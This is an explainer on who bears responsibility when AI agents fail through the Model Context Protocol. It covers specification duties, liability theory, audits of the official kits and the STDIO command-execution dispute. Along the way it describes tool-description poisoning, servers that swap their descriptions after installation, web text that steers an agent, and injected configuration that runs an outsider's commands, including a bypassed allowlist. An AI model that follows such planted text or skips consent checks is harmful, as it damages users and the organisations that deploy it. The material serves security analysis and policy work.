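# Who is responsible when AI agents fail through a shared tool protocol

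## What is a common tool protocol, and who are the parties around it?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next and other software carries out the decision. A language model on its own only produces text. It can list the steps for arranging a meeting, but someone else has to perform them, and *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes the user of such a model as its hands. In an agent, software performs the steps instead, in a loop. It scans the model's output for a request to act, carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then picks the next step. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses this ability to act to distinguish agents from chatbots, which only answer.

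A tool is a function that an AI agent's model can call by name to do something, such as search a database, edit a file or send a payment. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study of 177,436 published tools, separates tools that read or analyse information from those that change something outside the agent. Tools that change things made up an estimated 27% of use in November 2024 and 65% in February 2026, based on download counts. An agent that can only read may mislead its user, but one that can delete records or move money can also harm people who have never heard of it.

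A tool protocol is a shared set of message formats and rules that lets any compliant agent application use any compliant tool. The main example is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in November 2024. Its documentation compares it to a USB-C port, which is a fair description of the standard connection, but MCP also carries ordinary English sentences that a model reads and acts on. The organisations behind the application and the tool may have no contract with each other and may not know the other exists. If an agent then deletes the wrong thing, it is not obvious who should have prevented it, who has to fix the cause, or who pays.

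### From custom connectors to a shared standard

Long before MCP, developers connected models to outside systems by writing a separate connector for each pairing of application and data source, which *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) calls "bespoke glue code". Ten applications and a hundred services could need a thousand connectors. With a common protocol, each application and each service implements the standard once, for a total of 110 implementations.

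The old method of writing glue code was wasteful, but it kept together work that MCP separates. The team that built the application usually wrote both the text that told the model what the tool did and the code that called the outside service. If the connector failed, one company could read and correct both parts. A second company was still involved, since the service had its own programming interface and terms of use, but it had written that interface for programmers rather than models. Vendor plugins, such as OpenAI's, came between glue code and MCP. They standardised how developers described a tool but tied those developers to a single model vendor.

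MCP began in the summer of 2024, when David Soria Parra pitched the idea to Justin Spahr-Summers, a colleague at Anthropic. Anthropic announced the release on 25 November in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, explaining that every new data source had required its own custom implementation. Its rival OpenAI added support in late March 2025, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI adds support for Anthropic's MCP LLM connectivity protocol* (2025) reported, and Google, another rival, followed in April. By then the coding tools Zed, Replit, Windsurf, Cursor and VS Code had also adopted it, according to the technology site Neowin. In December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation (2025), a new body under the non-profit Linux Foundation.

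The best current measure of adoption comes from the protocol's two lead maintainers. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports more than 700 million downloads of the MCP development kits in the thirty days to 23 November 2026, up from about 90 million a month a year earlier. Developers use these kits to build either end of a connection. The figure is a better guide to growth than to the number of agents at work, because a download doesn't show that an agent has called a tool, and automated build systems download the same package repeatedly.

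Separate agent-to-agent protocols, such as A2A, govern how one agent hands a task to another; MCP mainly governs how an agent reaches a tool.

### One call, from start to finish

Suppose an employee of a small software firm asks a coding assistant to remove an old code repository (a project's stored files and their history). The coding assistant is the host application, which runs the agent, passes text to the model and forwards the model's tool calls. The firm keeps its code with an online hosting service. That service operates a tool server, which is a program that offers tools to agents through the protocol.

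The host application first requests a list of the server's tools. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the relevant part of the specification, sets out what each entry contains: a name, a plain-language description, and a formal statement of the inputs the tool accepts. The server author writes all of this and may change it later. At this stage the server receives very little information in return, mainly the host application's stated name and version and any credential sent with the request. Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) announced a public test that gives server authors more room to instruct the model. In the test, a server can supply "skills" alongside its tools, which are written guidance on how to carry out a whole piece of work.

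Next, the host application gives the model the tool descriptions, together with the employee's request and the host maker's own instructions. MCP does not regulate this step, because the protocol ends at the host application. The host maker decides which tools the model learns about and what other text accompanies them. The model provider, the company that trained the model, is therefore at neither end of the protocol, even though its model will make the decision. What the provider can see depends on how the host reaches the model. If the model runs on the provider's machines, the provider's systems receive the text. But Canale and Soulis list several other routes, among them cloud platforms that resell access, relays that offer a model under an unrelated web address, and openly released models running on the user's computer, which send the provider nothing.

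The model then proposes a call, which is a short structured text that names the deletion tool and the repository. It relies on the server's description of the tool because it never reads the server's code. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an example in which the description and the code did not match. The server had an innocuous description that advertised Google Maps look-ups, but its code assembled a different internet address and contacted that instead.

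Nothing has happened to the repository yet. The host application now decides whether to send the call, and it is the only participant that can see the whole exchange. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) gives it the job of enforcing security policies and consent requirements. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to refuse a call. In practice, control over this step is divided. The host maker builds the confirmation prompt, the firm may set a policy on when it appears, and the employee may click through it or turn it off. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for example, has a mode called "dangerously-skip-permissions".

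If the call goes ahead, the server receives the name of the tool, the inputs and a credential. It does not receive the conversation, because the protocol's designers wanted servers to see only what they need. This is good for privacy, but it means that when the hosting service gets a well-formed request to delete a named repository, it cannot tell whether the employee asked for that one or the model confused two similar names.

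The credential determines how much damage an instruction can do. A remote server usually acts on a token or key that stands for the user's account. PostHog, an analytics company, reports in its *MCP leaderboard* that 83.9% of sign-ins to its own tool server go through OAuth, a standard way to grant an application access without handing over a password. The rest use a personal key. A local server runs on the user's own computer. Bühler and colleagues point out that many local servers inherit the agent's operating-system privileges and run without isolation, so a server meant only to fetch web pages may also be able to open private files.

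A server can also request input from the user before it acts. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Claude重磅升级MCP* (2026), gives two examples from the November 2026 update to Claude. GitHub can require the user to type a repository's name before an agent deletes it, and the database company Supabase can ask for confirmation before a destructive command. This gives the server's author some of the control over consent that the host application otherwise holds. But the request and the answer both travel through the host application, so the author has to trust that a person saw the request and answered it.

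Finally the server returns a result, perhaps a line of text reporting that the repository has been deleted. The host application adds this to what the model has read, and the model either proposes another call or tells the employee that the work is done. Neither the host application nor the model has observed the deletion, so both rely on the server's report. The server has information about what it did but not about why. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) found that the specification left detailed logging to implementers and that many kept minimal records or none. Since then, the July 2026 revision has required every request to carry the protocol version and has moved the host application's stated identity into the request itself.

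Real tasks chain many such calls. Bühler and colleagues describe an agent that writes documentation for a program. It reads the source files through one server, fetches web pages through another, and saves the finished text through the first. The two servers are not directly connected, and by design neither can inspect the other. If a sentence on a fetched web page leads the model to overwrite the wrong file, the file server receives only an instruction to write.

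### The parties

In the deletion example, the model provider and the host maker might be the same company, as when Claude runs inside Claude Code, or two different ones. In one week this autumn, PostHog's single server received 64.8% of its calls from Anthropic's models, 32.1% from OpenAI's and 2.1% from xAI's, through more than a dozen host applications. PostHog knows this largely because the agents report which model they run on. A server author does not choose which models will read a tool's description, and has limited means of checking which ones do.

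Stein finds that server authors include agent developers such as Anthropic, software services such as Asana, an established business (Griffin Bank), and many open-source developers. AI coding tools helped write 62% of the new servers that appeared in February 2026. A tool may therefore come from a bank with a compliance department or from one person working in their spare time, and the protocol treats their servers alike.

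Registries are catalogues where people find the servers that authors publish. The official registry opened in preview in September 2025. *Which MCP servers are actually installed?*, by the outside tracker AgentMarketIndex, put the number of listed servers at about 78,000 on 5 December 2026 and described a listing as a name, a package and sometimes a description. Such a listing helps users find the software but is not evidence that anyone has inspected it.

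The protocol steward maintains the specification. Anthropic held this role at first, and the Agentic AI Foundation has held it since December 2025. The steward takes no part in the calls that other people's software makes under the protocol's rules. However, the foundation is not fully separate from the other parties. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that eight companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had each paid $350,000 for influence over its strategy, budget and choice of projects.

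The deploying organisation is the small software firm, which uses the agent for its own purposes and gives it access to the firm's systems. The firm may not have knowingly granted all of this access. Canale and Soulis cite industry measurements from nearly 10,000 developer environments, which found at least one MCP server on the machines of 50.8% of developers, including servers missing from the central inventory. The end user is the employee who types the request and, if the host application asks, approves the call. Somebody using an agent at home is both the end user and the deploying party.

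The remaining party is the outsider who is harmed. Suppose the deleted repository held the code behind a booking service, and a hotel that relied on the service lost two days of reservations. The hotel installed nothing, approved no tool call, and may not know that an agent was involved.

One company can hold several of these roles. Google trains the Gemini models, builds applications that host agents, helps to fund the steward, and operates more than fifty tool servers through Google Cloud. Its responsibility for a failure depends on the role in which it acted. The EU's AI Act defines its own legal roles, which do not match these exactly.

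### Four meanings of "responsible"

People who argue about whether a company is responsible for an agent's failure are often arguing about different things. There are at least four to distinguish.

The duty to repair falls on whoever has to remove the cause of a failure, whether law, contract or only professional custom imposes it. It applies even if nobody has been harmed. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that, in a controlled test, researchers at the security firm Alt Security got past some of the authentication checks in a tool server from Amazon Web Services. Amazon confirmed the flaw in October 2026 and told users to upgrade. Even in this simple case, the work was divided between Amazon, which could write the corrected version, and its users, who had to install it. The firm had also privately reported dozens of other flaws in various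 companies' MCP software, and many were still unfixed in late November.

A company owes its regulatory duties to a public authority. These duties may require it to assess risks, keep records, report a serious incident or withdraw a product, and it can breach them without injuring anyone. A company may also have done everything its regulator asked and still have built the agent that deleted the hotel's bookings. Any fine ordinarily goes to the state rather than to the hotel.

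Liability to a victim is the obligation to compensate the person harmed. The hotel has to find a defendant and a legal ground for the claim, and usually has to show that something the defendant did, or failed to do, caused the loss. More than one party may be liable for the same damage.

The loss each party finally bears is what remains after all compensation and insurance payments. The software firm might compensate the hotel in full and then seek repayment from the host maker, but their contract might cap the host maker's liability at a few months' fees. An insurer might pay instead. The server author, whose tool was at fault, might be an unpaid volunteer with no money to recover. If the hotel's lost bookings come to less than the cost of a lawyer, the hotel will probably bear the loss itself, even if another party was legally liable.

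## How does a standard interface change who can prevent a failure?

For ten host applications and 200 tools, a shared protocol replaces up to 2,000 custom connectors with 210 implementations. Without the protocol, developers would build only the connectors that seemed worth the effort, so someone would have decided to connect each pair. Once the 210 implementations exist, all 2,000 pairings work, including those nobody has considered.

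Building a custom connector also brought two organisations into contact. The developer read the tool maker's documentation, registered for access and accepted terms of use. For an important connection, the two companies might negotiate over testing, support and advance notice of changes. A protocol makes most of this contact unnecessary, which is much of its appeal. But the contact gave people a chance to notice that two products did not fit together, and a reason to tell each other when something broke.

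### No contract and no joint review

Without a contract between them, neither the host maker nor the server author can require the other to give warning before changing its product, or to share its records after a failure. The deploying organisation may have a contract with each, which would make it the only contractual link between the two.

This loss is easy to exaggerate. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) described the market for AI services sold over the internet before MCP existed. Providers offered standard-form contracts, at least to smaller customers, and made few checks, if any, on who those customers were or what they intended. A small developer had a contract but little say over its terms. But the developer wrote the connector, so one identifiable person had the job of making the two products work together.

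With a protocol, it may be nobody's job to test how tools work together. A user can add a new server long after the host maker releases the application, and the model selects tools during the task. Two hundred tools form 19,900 possible pairs, or 199,000 combinations if each pair can run in any of ten host applications. Nobody could test them all, and different models and longer chains of calls would add more.

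Cobbe and colleagues described an earlier version of this problem. In one of their examples, software that detects a face in a video sends the image to a separate recognition service, which may then trigger an alert in a third system. Each service's result determines what happens next, so the full list of companies involved may become clear only after the outcome. A reviewer could still find the possible branches by reading that application's code, but this doesn't work when a language model chooses the route, because the code doesn't list the branches.

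### What each party can see

Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a party cannot see who else is involved. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those parties deal with, but little beyond that. The horizon can be even closer for the developer of an MCP server, because the server receives a request without the conversation that led to it.

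The same limit applies to the text that steers the model. *Position is Power* (2025), a study of the standing instructions that companies give to language models, points out that each organisation in a chain can add instructions but sees only its own. Similarly, whoever writes a tool description does so without seeing the other descriptions the model will read with it. Commercial secrecy probably makes the problem worse. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) suggests that secrecy is the most likely reason companies do not pass on what they know about risks.

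The host application is the exception, but the company that wrote it may never receive the data that passes through it. If the application runs on the deploying organisation's computers, they can hold a complete record of a failure while the people able to correct the software know nothing about it.

Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases no party knows enough about both how a system is made and how it is used to assess the risks reliably. They infer this from how the industry works and don't measure how much of the supply chain particular companies can see. Better evidence is scarce, and *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes the documentation of relationships between organisations in these chains as relatively underdeveloped.

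### A failure between two working parts

Suppose a firm's agent uses two tool servers by different authors, one for customer records and one for billing. The records server has a tool that lists inactive customers, where "inactive" means they have not logged in for 90 days. The billing server has a tool that closes the accounts of inactive customers, where "inactive" means their contracts have ended. An employee asks the agent to tidy up inactive accounts. The model sends the records server's list to the billing server, which closes the accounts of 140 customers who pay every month but rarely log in.

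Both servers worked as their authors intended, and every message met the specification. MCP lets the billing server define the form of its inputs, such as a list of account numbers, but it cannot check that two authors mean the same thing by "inactive". Neither author could have found the problem by testing one server alone. A developer writing a connector between the two systems would have had to match one company's "inactive" to the other's, and might have asked what each meant. The developer could still have made a mistake, but it would have been in one piece of code with one author.

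Philosophers call the wider difficulty the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to an outcome, it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible for it. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in a 1996 essay, *Accountability in a Computerized Society*. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) lists the four levels where she found the problem. Companies often have nobody responsible for every development decision, separate groups of engineers write separate modules, programs depend on other programs, and hardware may fail in ways that look like software faults. Nissenbaum also observed that the most obvious cause of a mishap is often some distance from where people made the decisions. In the example, the billing server closed the accounts, but the error came from how the model read two descriptions, and the firm had given the agent permission to act on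 that reading.

Much of the software Nissenbaum had in mind came as a finished product from one vendor, so customers knew where to complain, however many people had worked on it. With a tool protocol, a combination of servers may have no vendor because the deploying organisation put it together, perhaps by letting an employee install a second server.

### What developers regard as their job

Even developers who could prevent a harm may believe that the work belongs to someone else. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (2022), Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 people on four continents who build AI systems, asking how they dealt with the harms their systems might cause. The participants included university researchers, open-source contributors, and employees of eight companies, from small start-ups to multinationals with more than 100,000 workers. Widder and Nafus then looked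 for themes in the transcripts.

Participants generally accepted that harm was possible, but thought that others in the chain had the duty to deal with it. One compared the work to making pipe-making equipment that a customer then used to make gun barrels: "I don't know how I stop [harm], because I didn't make the gun." An engineer who built machine-translation demonstrations from existing components thought the client who deployed the service had final responsibility. The engineer also did not take full responsibility for the components, because other people had written them.

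Widder and Nafus connect these attitudes to modularity, which means dividing software into parts so that a programmer can work on one without knowing the details of the rest. Modularity makes large programs manageable, but they argue that it also teaches developers to see people outside their module as none of their concern. Some participants behaved differently. One team removed features that would have made it easy to turn its software for detecting faces into software that identifies people. Others could still build such a system, but they would have to do more of the work themselves.

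The study predates MCP, and the researchers recruited partly through their own contacts, so we cannot infer from it how common these views are among server authors. But it does show that developers can feel responsible for less than they control. A protocol that lets authors publish tools without meeting any users seems likely to widen that gap.

### Who could prevent the harm most cheaply?

If fault is hard to locate, the law can impose strict liability, under which a party pays without proof that it was careless. According to Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review recent work, the many-hands problem has already prompted arguments for this approach. A strict liability rule would still need to specify which party should pay.

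Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar and judge, proposed the idea of the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have avoided the accident at the lowest cost. Pardolesi and Tassone explain in *Guido Calabresi on Torts* that the aim is to minimise the total cost of accidents, including injuries, precautions, spreading losses and running the legal system. In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972), Calabresi and Hirschoff preferred a strict-liability test to the Learned Hand test for negligence, under which a court asks whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Under their test, the court asks which party was in the best position to make that comparison and act on it, so the court need not make the comparison itself.

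Suppose 1,000 firms use the billing server through the same host application, and each year one in a hundred suffers a wrongful account closure that costs it $20,000. The total expected loss is $200,000 a year. Each party has one precaution available.

| Party | Precaution | Yearly cost | Loss prevented | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the billing server | Delay each closure by seven days so that the firm can reverse it | $10,000 | $160,000 | $150,000 |
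| Host maker | Ask the user to confirm each closure | $30,000 | $50,000 | $20,000 |
| Deploying organisations | Each firm checks its tools' definitions, at $300 a firm | $300,000 | $180,000 | −$120,000 |

The firms' own checks would prevent the most harm, but they cost more than they save because 1,000 firms repeat the same work. The server author is the cheapest cost avoider. Once the delay is in place, only $40,000 of expected loss remains, and the confirmation prompt would cost $30,000 to prevent about $10,000 of it. Making every party take every precaution would therefore waste money.

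Who is better placed to prevent a failure depends on the type of risk. A host maker can use the same prompt for destructive calls to all 200 tools. If the prompt prevented $10,000 of loss on just ten of them, it would be worth more than three times its cost. The host maker is therefore well placed to prevent harms that many tools have in common. A deploying organisation is better placed where its own circumstances are unusual. For a firm that would lose $1 million from a wrongful closure, the expected loss is $10,000 a year, or $2,000 with the delay in place, so a $300 check is still worth paying for.

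Calabresi's test works less well if the cheapest cost avoider doesn't know its role. The billing server receives a valid request to close 140 accounts, and its author may never hear that the request was a mistake. The threat of liability gives the author little reason to add a delay unless they can foresee the harm. An unpaid author may also be unable to compensate anyone, and might withdraw the tool to avoid liability. A company that charges for its server, or can insure it, is a much better candidate for liability.

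Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a simpler rule, the Downstream Principle, under which whoever accepts an output is responsible for accepting it. Under this rule, the agent software need not act on what the model proposes and should reject a false result from a tool. The agent's owner is ultimately responsible for it. The rule always identifies who is responsible, but it assumes that the recipient can tell a good output from a bad one. In the example, the host application received an accurate list of customers in the correct format, but had no information showing that the billing server used the word "inactive" differently.

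### The case for a written interface

Many custom connectors, however, had no written statement of what each side could expect, so after a failure the parties might first have to work out what the connector was meant to do. A tool description records some of these expectations. In the earlier example of a server that advertised Google Maps look-ups but contacted a different address, an investigator can compare the description with the code and see that the server is at fault. Burgess places responsibility downstream, but accepts that sufficiently detailed and fixed promises would make behaviour traceable to particular parts of a system.

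Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, similarly argues that standard documentation gives companies further down the chain the information they need to manage risk. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, are less confident, arguing that a company may receive information too late or in too little detail, and may have no technical means to monitor or stop the agent. They also note that many toolmakers fall outside the AI Act's main roles. Their objection is persuasive for the closed accounts, because a warning about the word "inactive" would have helped only if somebody had known to write one.

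A common format also lets a company put checks in one place. The host application can recognise a tool call from any server, log it and hold it for approval, whereas with 2,000 connectors, a firm that wanted to record every deletion would have to find the relevant code in each connector it used. A firm can also route its calls through a gateway, a program that applies the same rules to all of them. These checks can block a tool or limit what it may do, but they are no better than the model at detecting when two authors use a word differently.

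Repairs can spread the same way. If a tool has a custom connector in each of ten applications, a change to the tool may require ten corrections, but if it has one remote server, the author can correct that server and every user gets the new version at once. A server that runs on users' own computers is harder to repair because each user has to install the update. A weakness in the shared design may reach every product built on it, and the parties may disagree about who has to act, as they have over STDIO, MCP's method of connecting to a local server.

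Older software research gives this case qualified support. Widder and Nafus cite studies suggesting that modular programs may need fewer repairs and be easier to correct. Other studies found that too many small modules cause problems, which some researchers attribute to errors at the interfaces between them. These studies examined conventional programs, whose modules exchanged precisely defined data. MCP servers also supply English descriptions for a model to interpret, so the favourable results may not fully apply to them.

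A standard interface is therefore most likely to help where a fault lies inside one part, the description is precise enough to expose it, and someone can correct that part for everyone. Fragmentation is the greater danger where the harm depends on how several tools work together, particularly if employees can add new ones freely. A deploying organisation has some control over which situation it is in. If it approves only five tools, it has ten pairs to test, and an employee who knows the business could check how each tool defines "inactive". A sixth tool added without approval would create five more pairs that nobody may know about.

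## Who must fix a weakness in the shared design?

A deploying organisation can limit which tools its agents use, but it can't rewrite the protocol that connects agents to those tools. A fix could come from the people who write the specification, the maintainers of the official development kits, or the developers of the many products built on those kits. A change to the specification or the kits would reach the most users. In 2026, however, Anthropic and the security firm OX Security disagreed over whether one of the protocol's best-known weaknesses was a defect.

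### What the specification requires, and of whom

Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025) uses capitalized words to show how binding each rule is. MUST marks an absolute requirement, SHOULD marks a recommendation that a developer may set aside for a good reason, and MAY marks an option. These meanings come from an older internet convention and apply only when the words are in capitals.

One of the specification's principles is that "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but the "must" is in lower case, and the same page states that MCP cannot enforce its principles at the protocol level. It says that implementors SHOULD build consent into their applications. A host application that runs tools without asking therefore ignores strong advice but breaks no binding rule.

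The table shows the main duties that the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol sets out for tools, along with those in the protocol's *Authorization* (2026). Authorisation means deciding whose account a request may use and what it may do there. The specification's "clients" are the connectors inside a host application, so their duties fall to the host maker.

| Duty | Who has it | Strength |
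|---|---|---|
| Check a tool's inputs, control access, limit how often it runs and clean its output | Server author | MUST |
| Treat a tool's annotations as untrusted unless the server is trusted | Host maker | MUST |
| Show the user a tool's inputs and ask for confirmation of sensitive operations | Host maker | SHOULD |
| Check results before the model reads them, and log tool use | Host maker | SHOULD |
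| Use the protocol's authorisation system at all | Both | OPTIONAL |
| Accept only tokens issued for this server | Server author, if using authorisation | MUST |
| Send a server only tokens from that server's own authorisation service | Host maker, if using authorisation | MUST |

None of these duties falls on the model provider or the deploying organisation. The server author's duties are also firmer than most of the host maker's, even though the host application is the only participant with access to the whole exchange. For example, a volunteer who publishes a tool is required to check its inputs (MUST), while a large company that runs the agent is only advised to ask before a deletion (SHOULD).

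A server author can attach labels called annotations to a tool. Model Context Protocol (2026) lists four yes-or-no hints, including whether the tool only reads data and whether it may destroy something. The defaults are cautious, so a host application should assume that an unlabelled tool can make destructive changes. But an author can mislabel a tool by accident or on purpose, so the host maker MUST NOT rely on the labels of an untrusted server. The rule doesn't specify how to decide which servers to trust. It also can't stop a misleading tool description from reaching the model, which has to read the description to use the tool.

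### Authorisation and the revision of July 2026

The first version of MCP, released in November 2024, had no authorisation system. The March 2025 revision added one based on OAuth, the sign-in standard described earlier, but left much of the work of issuing tokens to server authors. In June 2025 the maintainers separated issuing tokens from checking them. An authorisation server issues the token, the tool server checks it, and the host application must name the server the token is for. This stops a token meant for one service from working at another, as long as everyone follows the rules.

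The separation suits a protocol that connects parties with no prior relationship. Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that the permissions in an MCP deployment may cross several organisations. The protocol's November 2025 revision made it easier for a host application to identify itself to a service it had not used before, by giving a web address where the application is described.

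The revision of 28 July 2026 tightened the system again. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records that host applications MUST now keep the credentials from each authorisation server separate and, if a sign-in reply names the server that sent it, MUST check that name before continuing. According to the same document, this check fixes a weakness that could lead an application to confuse two authorisation servers.

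Yet authorisation is OPTIONAL in both the June 2025 text (Model Context Protocol, 2025) and the July 2026 text. Both recommend the official rules for remote connections and advise against using them for local ones. All the new MUSTs therefore bind only developers who choose to use authorisation.

Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that the revision "shifts enforcement from the protocol to your endpoints and developers". The argument rests mainly on the removal of sessions. Until July, a host application and a remote server could open a session, whose identifier let the server link one request to the next. Each request is now independent. If a shopping server needs to remember a basket, it gives the model a basket number, called a handle, and the model repeats the number in later calls. Under the specification, the model "is responsible"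 for carrying the number forward.

A handle is ordinary text in the agent's conversation, so someone else may see it. The server author should therefore check on every call that the caller is entitled to use that basket. The specification gives this advice in a passage labeled non-normative, or not binding. Even so, a server that skipped the check would arguably breach the general rule that servers MUST control access.

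Kale is right that server authors now have more to do, but the protocol enforced little even before the revision. According to the November 2025 text, the protocol couldn't enforce its own security principles, and the NSA found before the revision that it left implementers to link a session to a person's identity. The revision added binding authorisation duties for host makers. It also required remote requests to carry the tool's name in a separate header, so a deploying organisation's gateway can block a tool without reading the whole message.

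In guidance published in May 2026, the NSA described MCP as "flexible and underspecified" and found that adoption had outpaced the security model. One of its concerns was that a server the user has accepted once can often gain new capabilities without further approval. In one demonstration the NSA cites, a malicious server showed a harmless description when the user installed it and replaced the description after its second use.

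The agency wanted clearer specifications, but most of its advice is for organisations that build or run MCP systems. It tells them to isolate tools from the rest of the computer, check every input, keep detailed logs, maintain an inventory of servers and scan their networks for unauthorised ones. These precautions are sensible, but each organisation has to pay for them separately. The guidance imposes no general duty on the protocol's maintainers to change anything.

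### Do the official kits follow the rules?

Most developers use an official development kit, which handles the protocol's messages for them, rather than working from the specification itself. A rule missing from the kit may therefore be missing from every product built on it. In *Compatibility at a Cost*, Yang, Bai and Lu (2026) compared all ten official kits with the 275 clauses they counted in the June 2025 specification. Only 59 clauses (21.5%) were unconditional MUSTs, while 78 were MUSTs that applied in particular circumstances and 138 were weaker than MUST.

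The ten kits use ten programming languages, so the researchers first converted each kit into a catalogue, in a common format, of its functions and the conditions under which they run. For every clause, a language model searched the catalogue, read the relevant code and judged whether the kit implemented the clause. A second automated step checked whether an attacker could use an omission to control a message's content or timing.

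The analysis found 1,270 omissions, ranging from 80 in the Go kit to more than 200 in the PHP kit. To test its accuracy, human reviewers examined 20 flagged and 20 unflagged clauses from each kit. On average, 14% of the flagged clauses were false alarms, but the rate for the Python kit was 35%.

The second step labelled 1,265 of the 1,270 omissions exploitable. It therefore does little to separate dangerous gaps from harmless ones, and the total number of omissions is more informative than the number labelled exploitable. The maintainers' response is better evidence that at least some of the gaps matter. They acknowledged 20 of the 26 reports that Yang and colleagues submitted and gave five a high priority.

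Across the ten kits, the specification's unconditional MUSTs gave 590 opportunities for an omission, and the researchers' analysis flagged 275 of them, or 47%. The rate for all the other clauses was 46%. These figures don't support the researchers' view that the specification's many optional clauses are to blame for the gaps. If kit developers skip binding rules about as often as optional ones, turning a SHOULD into a MUST will achieve little unless somebody also tests the kits.

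One of the acknowledged reports concerned the Python kit, which checked that a token existed and had not expired, but not which service had issued it. The specification forbids host applications from sending a server any token that the server's own authorisation service did not issue, so a developer who used the kit as intended could break this rule without knowing it. The maintainers gave the report their highest priority.

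Another report concerned the notice that a server SHOULD send when its tools change. The TypeScript kit sent the notice automatically, but the Python kit had a function for sending it and didn't call it when a tool changed. Yang and colleagues treat this as a way for a malicious server to change its descriptions unnoticed. A malicious author could suppress the notice whatever the kit did, so fixing the Python kit would mostly help users of honest servers.

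The whole analysis cost $541.87, or about 20 cents per check. This low cost is a strong practical reason to make the kit maintainers responsible for the repair, because they can test each kit once for everybody. They invited the researchers to contribute to the project's planned conformance tests, which suggests they agree.

### The STDIO dispute

Nobody disputed that a token from the wrong source was a fault. The argument over STDIO, the method for connecting to a server on the same computer, was harder to settle because the code did what its designers intended.

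The host application starts a local server by running a command from its configuration, which the user or the developer has usually written. OX Security found products in which an outsider could influence that configuration, for example through a web page or text that a coding assistant read, and so make the computer run a command of the outsider's choice. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* traces the weakness to the official kits, which pass the configuration to the operating system in every language they support.

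OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026, according to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*. Anthropic had given the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation a month earlier, but OX still described Anthropic as the maintainer and repeatedly asked it to fix the root cause. After Anthropic declined, OX published its findings in April.

OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* gives several measures of the problem that are easy to confuse. The 150 million downloads are of software in the affected supply chain, and many of those copies may never expose their configuration to an outsider. OX counted more than 7,000 publicly reachable servers (7,374, according to flyingpenguin) and estimated up to 200,000 vulnerable instances in total. The strongest evidence is narrower in scope, consisting of commands OX ran on six live commercial platforms, more than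 30 private reports to developers, and ten or more CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities). OX sells products that detect the weakness, so it had a commercial interest in a large headline figure.

Smimite, whose team maintains an MCP server, called the report well researched but thought its headline overstated the findings. In Smimite's reading, the report found that certain host applications let untrusted input reach the command that starts a server. That is a serious fault in those applications, but it doesn't put every MCP server at risk.

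#### Who said what

OX reports that Anthropic confirmed the behaviour was by design, called it a secure default and said cleaning the inputs was the developer's responsibility. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* found only the word "expected" on the record from Anthropic and treated the rest as OX's characterisation. Anthropic did not answer a request for comment. However, flyingpenguin reproduces a longer reply to OX, in which Anthropic described the behaviour as "an explicit part of how stdio MCP servers work" and defended the design as a secure default. That passage supports most of OX's summary but doesn't mention who should clean the inputs.

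LangChain, which makes a popular framework for building agents, said in a reply quoted by flyingpenguin that it is "the responsibility of the application author to validate and sanitize inputs". FastMCP, a framework for building MCP servers, did not consider the behaviour a vulnerability, because the specification calls for the host application to start another program. The coding tool Cursor replied that its users had to accept a change to the configuration first. Google's team for Gemini CLI, its command-line agent, called the behaviour a known issue with no fix planned soon.

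Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* states that a malicious local server can already run any code "by virtue of being run", and that the STDIO connection "is not a sandbox", meaning that it doesn't isolate the server from the rest of the computer. Under the policy, the project accepts responsibility for flaws in the specification and the official kits. But the policy also refers to a list of intentional behaviours that do not count as vulnerabilities, so the people who would have to fix the design also decide whether it is defective.

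#### The arguments over repair

The case for leaving the protocol alone is that STDIO exists to start programs. Users legitimately run servers they wrote themselves, with commands that no kit maintainer could predict. A kit can't distinguish a command written by the computer's owner from one that a stranger entered in a web form, but the developer who connected the form to the configuration can. On this view, blaming MCP is like blaming a programming language because its delete function deletes whichever file it is given.

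OX argued that one change in the kits would protect every product built on them. It proposed that the kits run only programs declared in advance, or only commands on an approved list. This is close to Calabresi's argument for placing the cost on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply. OX also had evidence that leaving the work to developers had failed, since many unrelated teams had made the same mistake. According to VentureBeat, OX objected to expecting 200,000 developers to clean their inputs. That figure overstates the number of repairs, because it is an estimate of running instances, and one product may account for thousands of them. But developers would still have to make many separate repairs, since OX also counted more than 200 affected open-source projects.

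OX's findings also show a weakness in its proposal to put a list of approved commands in the official kits. Upsonic, one of the affected products, already used such a list, and the researchers got round it. An approved command may be able to start other programs, so the list would have reduced the danger without removing it. It could also have stopped legitimate servers from working.

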